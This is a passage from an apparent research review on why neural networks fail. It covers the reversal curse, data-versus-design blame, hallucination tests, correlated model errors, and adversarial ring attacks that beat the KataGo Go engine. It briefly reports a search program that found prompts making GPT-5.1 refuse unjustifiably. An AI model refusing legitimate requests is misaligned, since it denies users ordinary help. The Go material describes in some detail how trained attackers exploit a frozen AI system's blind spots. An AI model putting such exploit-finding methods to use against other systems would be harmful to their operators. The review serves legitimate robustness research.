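Kim and colleagues found something closer to a single entry. In a successful model, they could describe each relation by a matrix M that gives a high score sᵀMo when person s has that relation to person o. Swapping the rows and columns of M gives the inverse relation, because oᵀMᵀs equals sᵀMo. A probe of this form was more than 95% accurate in the middle layers, and the matrix for "husband" identified wives when its rows and columns were swapped.

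They then edited the stored knowledge of models with and without the reversal curse, giving one woman a different husband. Both kinds of model learned the new fact, but only those without the curse usually also updated the new husband's wife and the children's father. Across models, the accuracy of the matrix probe closely predicted how well such changes spread to related facts.

How a network stores a fact matters when the fact changes. Two separate entries, one for each direction, are enough to answer questions about a fixed fact. But if an update changes only one of them, the network can give the new answer in one direction and the old one in the other. Kim and colleagues showed that a network can instead use one entry for both directions, but only in small models of an artificial world. They don't know whether large pretrained models store any of their knowledge this way.

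### Objective, representation or data

The studies disagree about the main cause of the reversal curse. Lv and colleagues emphasise next-token prediction, though they call it one of several factors. Wang and Sun argue that ordinary text contains more than enough examples of inverse relations, so the network must lack a suitable way to represent concepts. Ma and colleagues show that changing the training sentences can be enough to remove the curse.

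None of these explanations alone fits all the controlled comparisons. The Llama model trained with the Identity Bridge answered nearly all reverse questions about one-token names, so next-token prediction doesn't always cause the curse. Its accuracy fell to 10% for three-token names, which suggests that representation plays a role. But GLM went from 0% to 88% with the same names split into the same tokens, so multi-token names don't make reverse recall impossible. GLM also trained on the same facts in the same order both times, so one-way data can't be the whole explanation.

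These results can be explained if a network can recall A from B either because it was trained in that direction or because it learned a rule for inferring the reverse of a fact. Two-way text and masked objectives provide that training. Learning the rule seems to be much harder. It has worked with one-token names, with a network built to predict concepts, or with families whose shared names narrow down the answer, but even then not in every experiment.

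## How far blame can be divided between design and data

There is no single way to divide blame for the reversal curse between the training data and the model's design, meaning its architecture, input representation and objective. The failure needs both causes at once, and researchers have removed it by changing either the data or the objective.

### Two causes of one failure

The table shows whether a model can recall a fact in reverse, depending on whether its training text states the fact in one order or both and whether it trains on next-token prediction or on restoring hidden words.

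| Training data | Next-token objective | Masked objective |
|---|---|---|
| One order | Fails | Works |
| Both orders | Works | Works |

The top row comes from Coda-Forno and colleagues, and the bottom left from Zhu, Liu and colleagues, whose training text stated facts about jobs in both orders. "Works" is a simplification, because masked training did less well on harder facts. Zhu, Liu and colleagues also trained a diffusion model on their invented families. It did about four points better in reverse than forwards, although the text stated those facts in one order only. The bottom right is an inference, based on the reasoning that an objective that works with one order should also work with two.

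Only one of the four combinations fails, next-token prediction on one-way data, and changing either the objective or the data prevents the failure. Researchers can therefore correctly attribute the whole failure to whichever factor they change, so the two shares add up to 200%.

Epidemiologists know this problem well. *Educational note*, an article on types of causes, gives the example of phenylketonuria, which causes intellectual disability only in people who both have certain genes and eat a diet high in phenylalanine. *The causal pie model* uses the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman's example of a lamp that needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. Each is 100% responsible for the light, so their shares of responsibility add up to 500%.

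Fixing a failure by changing the data doesn't rule out the design as a cause. Similarly, a change of diet can prevent the effects of phenylketonuria, but the genes are still a cause. Zhu, Liu and colleagues closed the gap by adding data and still blame left-to-right prediction for the failure. Another researcher could cite the same experiment as evidence that the data was at fault, and the results wouldn't settle the disagreement.

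Blame is often hard to divide between design and data because their effects interact. The same training on word lists, for example, gave GPT-2 a much clearer U-shape than it gave Llama. Blame would be easy to divide if the effects simply added up. If a tokenizer raised the error rate by 5 points whatever the training text, and a gap in the text raised it by 10 points whatever the tokenizer, the tokenizer would account for a third of the increase. Some changes, such as StochasTok, are also hard to classify as either design or data.

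### Why an averaging rule doesn't settle it

Game theory has a standard rule for dividing a joint result, the Shapley value. It introduces the causes one at a time, records how much each adds when it arrives, and averages over all possible orders. Let F be the failure rate when only the causes in brackets are present. With two causes, the share of the data is

½ · [F(data) − F(neither)] + ½ · [F(both) − F(objective)].

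In the table, F(both) is 1 and the other three values are 0, so the data gets ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = ½. The objective gets the other half by the same calculation.

How much blame falls on design and how much on data depends on what the researcher substitutes for the original data and objective. Kitouni and colleagues tried several substitutes in their experiment with made-up keys and values. When they added a copy of the training text with all tokens reversed, a next-token model still never recalled a key from its value, because the reversal scrambled keys just as it scrambles names. When they hid a random proportion of the tokens, from none to all, recall was 100% in both directions.

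Suppose the alternative data is reversed tokens and the alternative objective is random-rate masking, and assume that the two together would also work. Changing only the data now achieves nothing, so F(objective) rises from 0 to 1. The data's share of the blame falls to zero and the objective receives all of it, although the model that failed has not changed.

The choice of objective matters as much. Kitouni and colleagues also tried masking at a fixed rate, as in the older language model BERT, and it reached only 22% in reverse and 21% forwards. One reason is that a key may have more tokens than the model ever has to restore at once. A researcher who had tried only this kind of masking might have concluded that the objective contributed little to the problem.

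The shares also depend on how finely we divide the causes. For one-token names, adding Identity Bridge statements to the training data removes nearly all of the failure, so we could count their absence as a third cause. If all three causes are necessary for the failure and share the blame equally, the design's share drops from a half to a third. If we instead split the design into two necessary parts, its share rises to two thirds.

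It is better to ask what share of failures a particular change would remove, with everything else held the same, than to divide blame between design and data. Each change has a definite answer, but several changes may each remove the same failure, so the shares needn't add up to 100%.

### Replacing attention while keeping the data

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, asked this kind of question about hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things fluently. They compared five pairs of similarly sized models, from about 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each pair had a Pythia model, which uses attention, and a Mamba model, which uses a state space design. Both families trained on the same collection of text with the same tokenizer.

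In the first test, each model in the largest pair correctly answered three of 200 obscure factual questions without any supporting text. Attention made no visible difference to recall, but a difference would be hard to detect with scores this low.

In the second test, the models read a short text in which one line was false, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and then answered a question about it. The test covered 111 facts and varied the length of the text and the position of the false line. The table shows how often the models repeated the falsehood after a 31-line text.

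| Sizes (Pythia / Mamba) | Pythia | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 94.6% | 50.8% |
| 1B / 790M | 97.3% | 70.9% |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 96.4% | 29.4% |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 95.5% | 76.3% |

Two controls rule out simple explanations. The Mamba models might have been unable to find the planted line, so the researchers also planted true statements of facts that the models didn't know. The two Mamba models with 790 million and 2.8 billion parameters gave the right answer in 14 of 14 and 7 of 8 cases. Mamba might also have resisted because it knew more facts, but the gap remained when the researchers counted only facts that both models in a pair knew. (They left out the smallest pair, which often couldn't read the planted line at all.)

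The difference between the architectures is convincing, but calling Pythia's answers errors is not. The prompt instructed the models to use only the text, and the question asked for the capital "according to the text", so "Sydney" is correct and a model that answers "Canberra" has not followed its instructions. The test shows that architecture affects how strongly a model relies on its prompt. Which architecture has the blind spot depends on whether the user wants the model to rely on the text.

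The same experiment also provides evidence about position bias. Pooled over the four larger pairs, Mamba followed the planted line 59.5% of the time when it came first, 47.3% in the middle and 63.7% at the end. Pythia's figures were 94.1%, 95.5% and 98.2%. A network without attention can therefore do worse when the line is in the middle, while a transformer trained on the same text shows no such drop at this length.

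Sadi and colleagues also tested a popular explanation of long false answers, that a model makes an early mistake and then supports it with more false claims, even though it could have answered correctly. They took 111 wrong answers from three chatbots and replaced the first false fact with the true one. Among the answers they could compare, the share with further errors fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But substituting a different false fact reduced further errors about as much, and when asked the question afresh, the models gave the right answer only twice. The early mistake did affect what followed, but it rarely displaced a correct answer that the models would otherwise have given.

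The claim about attention held in a narrower form, and the claim about commitment held only as a description of behaviour. The paper notes that the architectures differ in more than attention and that the experiments never varied the training data. The results don't show whether design or data contributes more to hallucination, and the paper doesn't claim that they do.

### When a better design replaces data

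*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) compared a wider range of architectures on identical artificial data. In one task, the model receives a shuffled list of links between items and must immediately name the item k steps further along the chain, without writing out the steps.

A transformer with RoPE, trained on chains of up to eight steps, scored close to zero even at four steps. Allen-Zhu then added Canon layers, which mix into each position a little of the three positions before it:

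h′ₜ = hₜ + conv(hₜ, hₜ₋₁, hₜ₋₂, hₜ₋₃),

where h is the vector at a position and conv is a weighted sum with learned weights. These layers increased the number of parameters by less than 0.5%, but the transformer now scored above 50% at eight steps. The training examples and their order were the same, so the original design clearly contributed to the failure.

Yet Allen-Zhu also writes that failures in complex reasoning typically come from deficiencies in the training data rather than limits of the architecture, and suggests this is because ordinary text has too few examples of high or intermediate difficulty. A model that never sees two-step problems may learn three-step ones only after very long training, if at all.

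The study takes this claim as a premise and doesn't measure it, but one of its results supports it. Models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, could only guess the answers to the simplest two-step questions. The models were given three people's birth years and told who else was born in the same year as each of them, then had to give the second group's birth years. Every architecture tested failed in this way, with or without Canon layers. Much smaller models learned to follow longer chains when trained on artificial data full of suitable examples.

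The two findings are compatible, since no design succeeded without suitable examples, but some did far better than others when given them. Allen-Zhu treats the gaps between designs as differences in how fast a network learns a skill within a fixed training budget, because a network that fails might succeed with more training. For example, architectures differed in storing facts when each invented biography appeared 100 times in training, but much less when it appeared 1,000 times. The apparent size of a design flaw can therefore depend on how much data the researcher supplies.

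How the designs ranked also depended on the skill. Once all the networks had Canon layers, those that replace attention with a recurrent mechanism that needs less compute stored about 40% more knowledge than transformers, but transformers could follow chains two to four times as long. Changing the architecture may therefore remove some blind spots and create others.

### Failures that come from particular examples

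Researchers can trace some failures almost line by line to causes in the data. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers assemble the data for this stage from many separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour, and a model may also learn accidental patterns in them.

Tülu 3, an assistant whose developers published its training data, tends to deny true statements about inventions. If asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it may reply that he didn't. Murray and colleagues traced this to about 250 training examples in which the right answer was to reject the question, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The model had apparently learned to answer questions of this form with a denial.

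They tested this by training models with different numbers of these examples, and with added examples of true inventions. Removing these examples or adding true inventions made the models deny fewer true facts. All of the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so the changes didn't just make them agree with everything.

A second case affected maths scores. In one collection of maths problems, 23% of the questions used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other maths collections. In that same collection, 65% of the answers called algebra software that Tülu 3 can't run. When researchers added LaTeX to ordinary maths questions without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 made fake calls to the software 50% more often and its accuracy fell.

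These failures come from patterns in the data rather than gaps in its coverage. Tülu 3's training mix contained 940,000 examples, and the problem came from what a few of them had in common. Adding varied data can therefore create a blind spot as well as remove one, if the new examples tie a behaviour to an irrelevant feature of the question.

Murray and colleagues contrast failures learned from data with failures that arise from architecture or optimisation, and they take successful tracing of a failure to training examples as evidence that it was learned from data. Their evidence that the examples mattered is strong, but they kept the network and the training method fixed, so they tested only the effect of the data. Another network or training method might have learned from the same 250 examples without starting to deny true facts.

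### What shared errors can show

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which might help show whether a common design is to blame. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among three wrong options.

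On a second set of 349 open models, average agreement on wrong answers was 42%, against 13% by chance. After allowing for size and accuracy, agreement was 7.6 percentage points higher for two models with the same architecture and 6.6 points higher for two from the same company. The 7.6-point difference may reflect shared data as well as design, because many of these models are modified versions of a few base models. Two models with the same architecture often started from the same weights, and so had the same early training data.

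More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They used a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

It is 0 if two models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 if they always agree.

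The hallucination study shows why the correction matters. The large Pythia and Mamba models both stated something false on 182 of its 200 obscure questions, which is no more overlap than chance predicts. Pythia stated something false on 187 questions and Mamba on 195, so unrelated models with those totals would be expected to overlap on 187 × 195 / 200, or about 182.

Goel and colleagues also made one small comparison that varies the architecture. Falcon's developers released both a transformer and a Mamba version with seven billion parameters. The table gives κ for these two and similar transformers from other companies, before and after training to follow instructions.

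| Models compared | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

They suggest that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. The first column fits this, since the two Falcon models resemble each other more than the Falcon transformer resembles other transformers. In the second column, the Falcon transformer is closer to the other transformers than to the Mamba version. In both columns, the Mamba version is less than half as similar to Llama and Mistral as the Falcon transformer is, which suggests that architecture matters a good deal. The comparison can't settle the question because it covers so few models and the two Falcon versions may not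 have trained on identical text.

Blame is hard to divide between design and data because today's leading models are so similar in both. Nearly all are transformers that predict the next token, and nearly all were trained on much of the same web text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. It lists overlapping training data, similar post-training and similar architecture as possible reasons, and the correlations fit all three equally well. To separate the effects of design and data, researchers would need sets of models in which each varies while the other stays the same.

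Some agreement between models' errors has nothing to do with design or data. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors, because they are off by the same amount each time. On a multiple-choice test, models may choose the same wrong option because it is much more plausible than the other wrong ones. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on correct answers that are marked as mistakes, which could make accurate models look more alike in their errors.

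### Which failures become known

Even with a perfect method for assigning causes, the best-known failures would be an unrepresentative sample. Letter counting and the reversal curse are famous because they are surprising and easy to demonstrate and describe. They also attract researchers who study architecture, because simple tasks suit proofs and small experiments. Few people remark on a model's ignorance of an obscure fact, although such failures must be far more common.

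An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model has 1,000 failures, and a better design would remove 100 of them. If half of those 100 become well known but only 2% of the other 900 do, the well-known failures will include 50 that a better design would remove and 18 that it wouldn't. A better design would then appear to remove 74% of all failures, when it would actually remove 10%.

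Repairs may add to the bias. Once a failure is well known, developers can add examples to the training data, so the failures that remain on the list are the ones that added examples didn't easily fix. Repairs can also have the opposite effect, since developers can fix a known flaw in a tokenizer, as they largely did for numbers.

Research methods also affect which failures get studied. Murray and colleagues found theirs with a search program that repeatedly wrote new prompts and kept those that produced the worst behaviour. In the final set for GPT-5.1, every prompt led to an unjustified refusal. This shows that such prompts exist and that the program can find them, but not how often ordinary users encounter them. Sadi and colleagues first wrote their own questions for the study of long false answers, but got at most one usable error. They then switched to obscure questions that the models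 mostly couldn't answer, which made it likely from the start that missing knowledge would be the main cause.

A random sample of failures would avoid these problems, but the researcher would first have to decide what counts as one failure. If miscounting letters is a single blind spot, then not knowing obscure facts might be one too. Counting every unknown fact separately would mean doing the same for every miscounted word, and the totals would then depend mostly on which questions the researcher chose to ask.

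## Whether self-play explains the blind spots of Go engines

Researchers have retrained Go engines with different networks or from different starting positions. These experiments show that the blind spot for rings isn't limited to convolutional networks, the usual type in Go engines, but they don't show that self-play causes it.

### How the attack works

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. The opponent captures the group by filling all its liberties. A group with two separate eyes (empty points that it encloses) is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

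KataGo, the strongest open-source engine at the time of these studies, combines a neural network with search. The network suggests moves and estimates who will win. The search tries out continuations and uses the network to evaluate them. The amount of search is measured in visits per move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

Wang and colleagues trained their attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but had no access to its weights. Their first attacker beat a version of KataGo that played without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game. After they blocked this with a fixed rule, a new attacker discovered the ring. Training this attacker took about a seventh of the computation used to train KataGo.

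The attacker places a small group where KataGo will surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, as an amateur would, but it doesn't. It typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before it loses the ring, often until one move before.

The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The attacker loses to human amateurs, so it doesn't beat KataGo by playing Go well. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. David Wu, KataGo's creator, told Scientific American that strong engines are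 "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

Other engines share the weakness. The attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, without having trained against either. These rates are low, but very high for a program that amateurs can beat. The misjudgement seems to transfer better than the attack. In comments on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu reports the same errors in four independently trained engines. He suggests that some engines are harder to attack only because their style of play leads less often to positions that trigger the errors.

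### The local-rule hypothesis

In a convolutional layer, each point on the board receives information only from itself and its immediate neighbours, so information about a distant stone has to travel through many layers. In the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu suggested that such a network learns a local rule for judging groups, in which each stone passes a running count of liberties to the next.

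Suppose a group is a chain of four sections with 2, 1, 0 and 2 liberties. The second section receives a count of 2 from one side and 0 + 2 from the other. It adds its own 1 and gets the correct total of 5. If the ends of the chain join to form a ring, each count travels round the ring, so the second section receives 2 + 2 + 0 from one side and 0 + 2 + 2 from the other. With its own 1, it gets a total of 9. Another lap would add 5 from each side, making the total 19.

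To avoid this error, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted. That takes more capacity and is harder to learn than the simple rule, which works for every group that doesn't loop back on itself. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common in training, and a few layers can recognise them. Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a better rule. He was more than 70% confident that "convnets + data scarcity" was the main reason for the blind spot.

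Wu found that breaking the ring usually removed the misjudgement, even when the group inside remained surrounded. Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed only by the stone that completed the ring. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed strongly. Later training on ring positions changed the same channels. This is good evidence that the network treats rings differently, but it doesn't show that the network counts anything twice.

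KataGo receives some liberty counts as input, so the network may also be miscounting something other than liberties. Wu suspects that it overcounts eyes in the same way. A group with two eyes is safe whatever surrounds it, so this mistake would lead the network to judge a doomed ring completely safe, which would fit KataGo's extreme confidence.

KataGo's network doesn't process the board purely locally. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that he added components that combine information from the whole board in a single layer. However, these whole-board totals don't show which eyes or liberties belong to which group, so the network could still need a local rule to determine that.

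### Replacing the convolutional network

To test whether convolution causes the blind spot, Tseng and colleagues trained an engine with a vision transformer, in which attention can connect distant parts of the board within one layer. Their method was otherwise similar to KataGo's. The engine learned only from its own games, so it can't have picked up the blind spot from a convolutional engine's games. With 32,768 visits, it reached roughly the level of the best human players, or "just shy of superhuman" according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

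The original attacker, which had never trained against the transformer engine, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training against this engine, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. That training took about 410 days of computation on one graphics processor, compared with 563 for training the engine itself. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11, so the distance information has to travel on a full board can't be the whole problem.

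Tseng and colleagues draw two conclusions that differ in strength. In their introduction, they say that "a likely remaining candidate is the self-play training process", but later they say that the shared weakness is "either AlphaZero-style training or deep learning more generally". AlphaZero-style training combines self-play with search, and almost all strong Go engines use it.

The experiment supports the second conclusion better. Besides using self-play, the transformer and the convolutional engines are all deep networks with a fixed number of layers, and all learn by gradient descent to predict the moves chosen by search and the winner of each game. Replacing one type of network with another can't show which of these shared features matters. The researchers also acknowledge that a much deeper transformer, or some other architecture, might not have the problem.

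The result shows that an engine can have the blind spot without convolution. But convolution may still contribute to it in KataGo, since the same failure can have different causes in different systems. A broader form of Wu's hypothesis is also consistent with the result, because a transformer could learn to pass counts between neighbouring stones if that worked in nearly all its training games. Before the experiment, Wu had said he didn't know whether a transformer would do better.

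### Adding rings to the training data

If rings are too rare in self-play, adding more should help. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. They later added more kinds of ring and raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Wu reported that the network's judgement of many such positions changed dramatically within two months. He took this as further evidence that rings had been too rare for the network to learn about them.

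By May 2023, KataGo won all 50 test games against the original attacker, even when its search was limited to 32 visits per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won again with a slightly different ring. Tseng and colleagues then attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on ring positions for longer. In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from two of the new attackers to the training data, but another attacker beat the May 2024 version with a larger, oblong ring.

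Tseng and colleagues also tried a more intensive defence. They started with the 2022 version of KataGo and alternated between training the engine against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved engine. In each of nine rounds, the engine played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. The final engine could beat all eight attackers from the earlier rounds, but not the ninth. A separately trained attacker, which had never played the engines from the intermediate rounds, also beat it at moderate amounts of search.

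The table shows how often attackers using rings won against the different engines.

| Engine | Attacker | Engine's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained | 4,096 | 75% |
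| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 4,096 | 59% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |

The defences did make the engines harder to beat, especially when the engines searched more. But the final engine from the nine-round defence was weaker than the 2022 version of KataGo, which beat it in 66% of games at equal search.

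These results fit the view that the training data covers too few kinds of ring. Rings differ in size, the number of liberties each side has, the eyes they contain and whether other groups nearby are also at risk. Wu told Go Magic that such features combine into far too many cases to cover by hand. Once an attacker finds a weakness that works, it gains little by finding another, so nine attackers can produce many games that contain only a few kinds of ring.

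The results are equally consistent with the engines having learned a poor representation of rings. The rings that Tseng and colleagues describe differ only slightly to a human, and the usual defence against all of them is to capture the group inside. A network that represented rings as a general concept should have been able to apply what it learned from one variant to the next. The researchers conclude that the engines fail to represent rings even when their training includes many examples in which rings decide the game.

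Both explanations may be right, because how much data a network needs depends on what it learns from each example. People can often understand rings after seeing a few. But if a network needs separate examples for every combination of size, eyes and liberties, even millions of games may not cover enough of them.

Self-play can teach a network about a position that normal games almost never reach, provided that training includes it. One such position is Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection from the early 1700s. It contains a huge group that looks capturable but can't be captured at once without losing a larger fight. According to Wu, an engine trained only on normal games is basically hopeless at it. When he had KataGo play against itself from that position for a week, it found promising moves that he had not seen in earlier analyses. But the network only had to learn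 one starting position, while a defence against ring attacks has to work for a whole class of positions.

Forgetting is a different problem from lack of coverage. Another participant in the discussion with Wu suggested that a network unable to recognize rings in general might learn to defend against them in one corner of the board. It would then lose to rings in another corner, learn about those and forget the first lesson, and the cycle would repeat. The nine-round experiment doesn't fit this prediction, because the later engines still beat the earlier attackers. Their training data included games from all previous rounds, which probably prevented forgetting, but new attackers still found other variants.

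Tseng and colleagues also found a blind spot that doesn't involve rings, so an explanation that applies only to rings can't account for it. In the gift attack, the engine needlessly gives up two stones. It would normally be able to capture one in return, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids that capture, and the attacker uses the delay to rescue a group that had seemed lost. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits, although the network's input marks the moves that this rule forbids. More search reduced the attack's success faster than it did for ring attacks.

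### Training on human games

A direct test of whether self-play causes the blind spots is to train a network on human games instead. Ju, Wu and colleagues did this in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), although they were studying whether adding attention helps a network use information from the whole board. They trained two networks on the same million games by strong players on a Go server. One network had ten convolutional blocks, and the other replaced three of these with transformer blocks.

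The researchers then had both networks play the original ring attacker from 24 positions that already contained a ring, with 30 games from each position. The convolutional network lost 70.44% of these games, and the mixed network lost 23.91%.

A network can therefore have this blind spot without learning from self-play. Narrow data could still be the cause, because large rings are also rare in human games, even though those games may be more varied than self-play in general. Wu says that notable cases among top professionals appear only every few years and usually make the news in the Go world.

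The experiment also shows that the design matters, since both networks trained on the same games, but attention didn't solve the problem. Ju and colleagues measured how well each network predicted who would own the points on the board at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 to 1. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. Confidently wrong answers everywhere would give an error of 4, while answering 0 everywhere, meaning "undecided", would give 1. The mixed network was much less wrong about these positions, but by this measure it did no better than answering 0 everywhere.

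These results are compatible with those of Tseng and colleagues. In both studies, a network with attention did fairly well against the original attacker, which had learned to exploit convolutional engines. Only Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new network, and the attacker's success then rose sharply. The mixed network might have done much worse if Ju and colleagues had done the same. Ju and colleagues also didn't train the same two networks by self-play, so their study doesn't show whether training on human games made the blind spot better or worse.

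*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, by Kong, Ram and Yu, used simpler games to test another part of self-play, the signal it gives the network. They trained engines on Connect Four and on Chomp, a game in which players take turns biting pieces off a chocolate bar. Perfect play is known for the boards they used, so they could check every move. Self-play produced strong but imperfect engines. When they added perfect moves as training targets, the engine played whole games of Chomp perfectly on a 10-by-11 board and almost perfectly on a 9-by-10 board. It improved at Connect Four but still made mistakes.

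In Chomp, the engine could learn from better targets what ordinary self-play had failed to teach it, which makes a similar explanation for Go more plausible. But nobody knows perfect play for full-sized Go, and Chomp has a simple mathematical structure that may make the missing skill unusually easy to teach.

KataGo has had transformer networks since 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that they make its analysis service significantly stronger, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Greater average strength doesn't show that the new networks can handle rings, since the convolutional versions were also far stronger than any human and still mishandled them. Testing this properly would require training attackers against the new networks.

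### What failures of language models imply

The view that self-play causes the blind spots of Go engines can rest on any of three claims about the narrow data it produces. The first is that blind spots arise only from narrow data, so broad training would prevent them. The second is that any system trained on narrow data will have blind spots. The third and most modest is that narrow data caused the blind spots in these engines.

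Blind spots don't require narrow training data, since language models are trained broadly and still have them. Their data may still be narrow in the relevant respects, but even abundant examples don't always help, since the small transformers failed to learn parity despite having them.

The same reply also makes the claim much weaker, because after any failure one can say that the data must have lacked the right examples. To make the claim testable, one has to specify in advance which examples would be enough.

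Language models weren't trained on narrow data, so their failures provide almost no evidence on whether narrow data is enough to cause blind spots. That evidence has to come from systems trained on narrow data. Some of these generalise well, such as the recurrent network that learned to count from a single training example. The two networks trained on the same human games also made very different numbers of mistakes. The harm from narrow data therefore depends on the system's design.

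The failures of language models also aren't much evidence about what caused the blind spot for rings, since they may have different causes. They undermine one argument for blaming self-play, that a more broadly trained system wouldn't have such failures. But they don't weaken the direct evidence, such as the rarity of rings in self-play and the fact that play improved after developers added rings to the training.

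### Why the comparison is loose

People run into errors with letter counting and reversed facts in ordinary use, whereas Wang and colleagues found the ring attack by training a program specifically to beat one fixed opponent. As far as they know, nobody had exploited the weakness before, although KataGo had been public since 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals used it. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) notes that the positions rarely occur in human games but that a simple strategy can produce them reliably.

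A search for the worst case can succeed even if a system's training covers almost everything, because an attacker needs only one gap and a frozen opponent can't learn to close it during the search. The ring attack would be better compared with prompts that researchers have optimised to make a language model fail. Letter counting is more like a weakness that a Go engine shows in its normal games.

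Go networks and language models also have little in common in their design. A Go network receives the whole board with each point as a separate input, so no tokenizer groups the stones together. It has no causal mask to keep it from using information about one part of the board when processing another, and it isn't trained to predict the next token of a text. The main explanations for miscounted letters, position bias and reversed facts therefore don't carry over directly. Wu's idea of a count that goes wrong over long distances is closer to language models' trouble with long lists, but the proposed mechanisms differ.

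Go engines also search ahead, which should help them avoid mistakes, but the search uses the same network to evaluate positions. It may therefore have to reach the capture before it shows that the ring is in danger. This may explain why more search helps against attacks on rings but doesn't make an engine safe from them.

Self-play differs from ordinary pretraining on text mainly in that the engine influences its own training data. If the network wrongly evaluates a ring of stones as safe, neither side may try to capture it. The ring then survives to the end of the game, and the result reinforces the error. Random moves and search can break this loop, but perhaps too rarely. A language model's training text stays the same whatever the model gets wrong, so ordinary pretraining has no such loop, and we can't tell from language models' failures whether one operates in Go.

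### Experiments that could identify the cause

One useful experiment would be to train two identical networks, one on human games and one on self-play games, with the same number of rings in each set. If self-play itself is the problem, the network trained on human games should judge rings better. If the problem is that rings are rare, the two networks should judge them about equally well, and both should improve as the number of rings increases. Ju and colleagues have run part of this comparison, but without a matching network trained by self-play.

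Another experiment would vary the opponents. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues suggest training an engine against a population of different strategies instead of only copies of itself. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, was trained this way. If an engine with KataGo's network and training budget became much harder to attack after playing varied opponents, that would be strong evidence that ordinary self-play explains the blind spots. Researchers would also need to count the rings in its games, because the population might help only by producing more of them.

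To test whether thin coverage or a poor representation causes the blind spot, researchers could vary how many kinds of ring the training data includes, keep the number of examples fixed, and test the network on kinds they left out. If it improved steadily on these as the variety increased, coverage would be the main problem. If it learned only the kinds it was trained on, no matter how many, it would lack a general way to represent rings.

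To test Wu's hypothesis more directly than by replacing convolution with attention, researchers could give a network a component that identifies all the stones in a group and counts each eye and liberty only once, then train it by ordinary self-play. If the blind spot disappeared without adding rings to the training games, the usual networks' way of counting would be part of the cause.

All these experiments would need new attackers trained against each engine with the same computing budget. Otherwise, an engine might look robust only because the attackers were trained to beat a different one.
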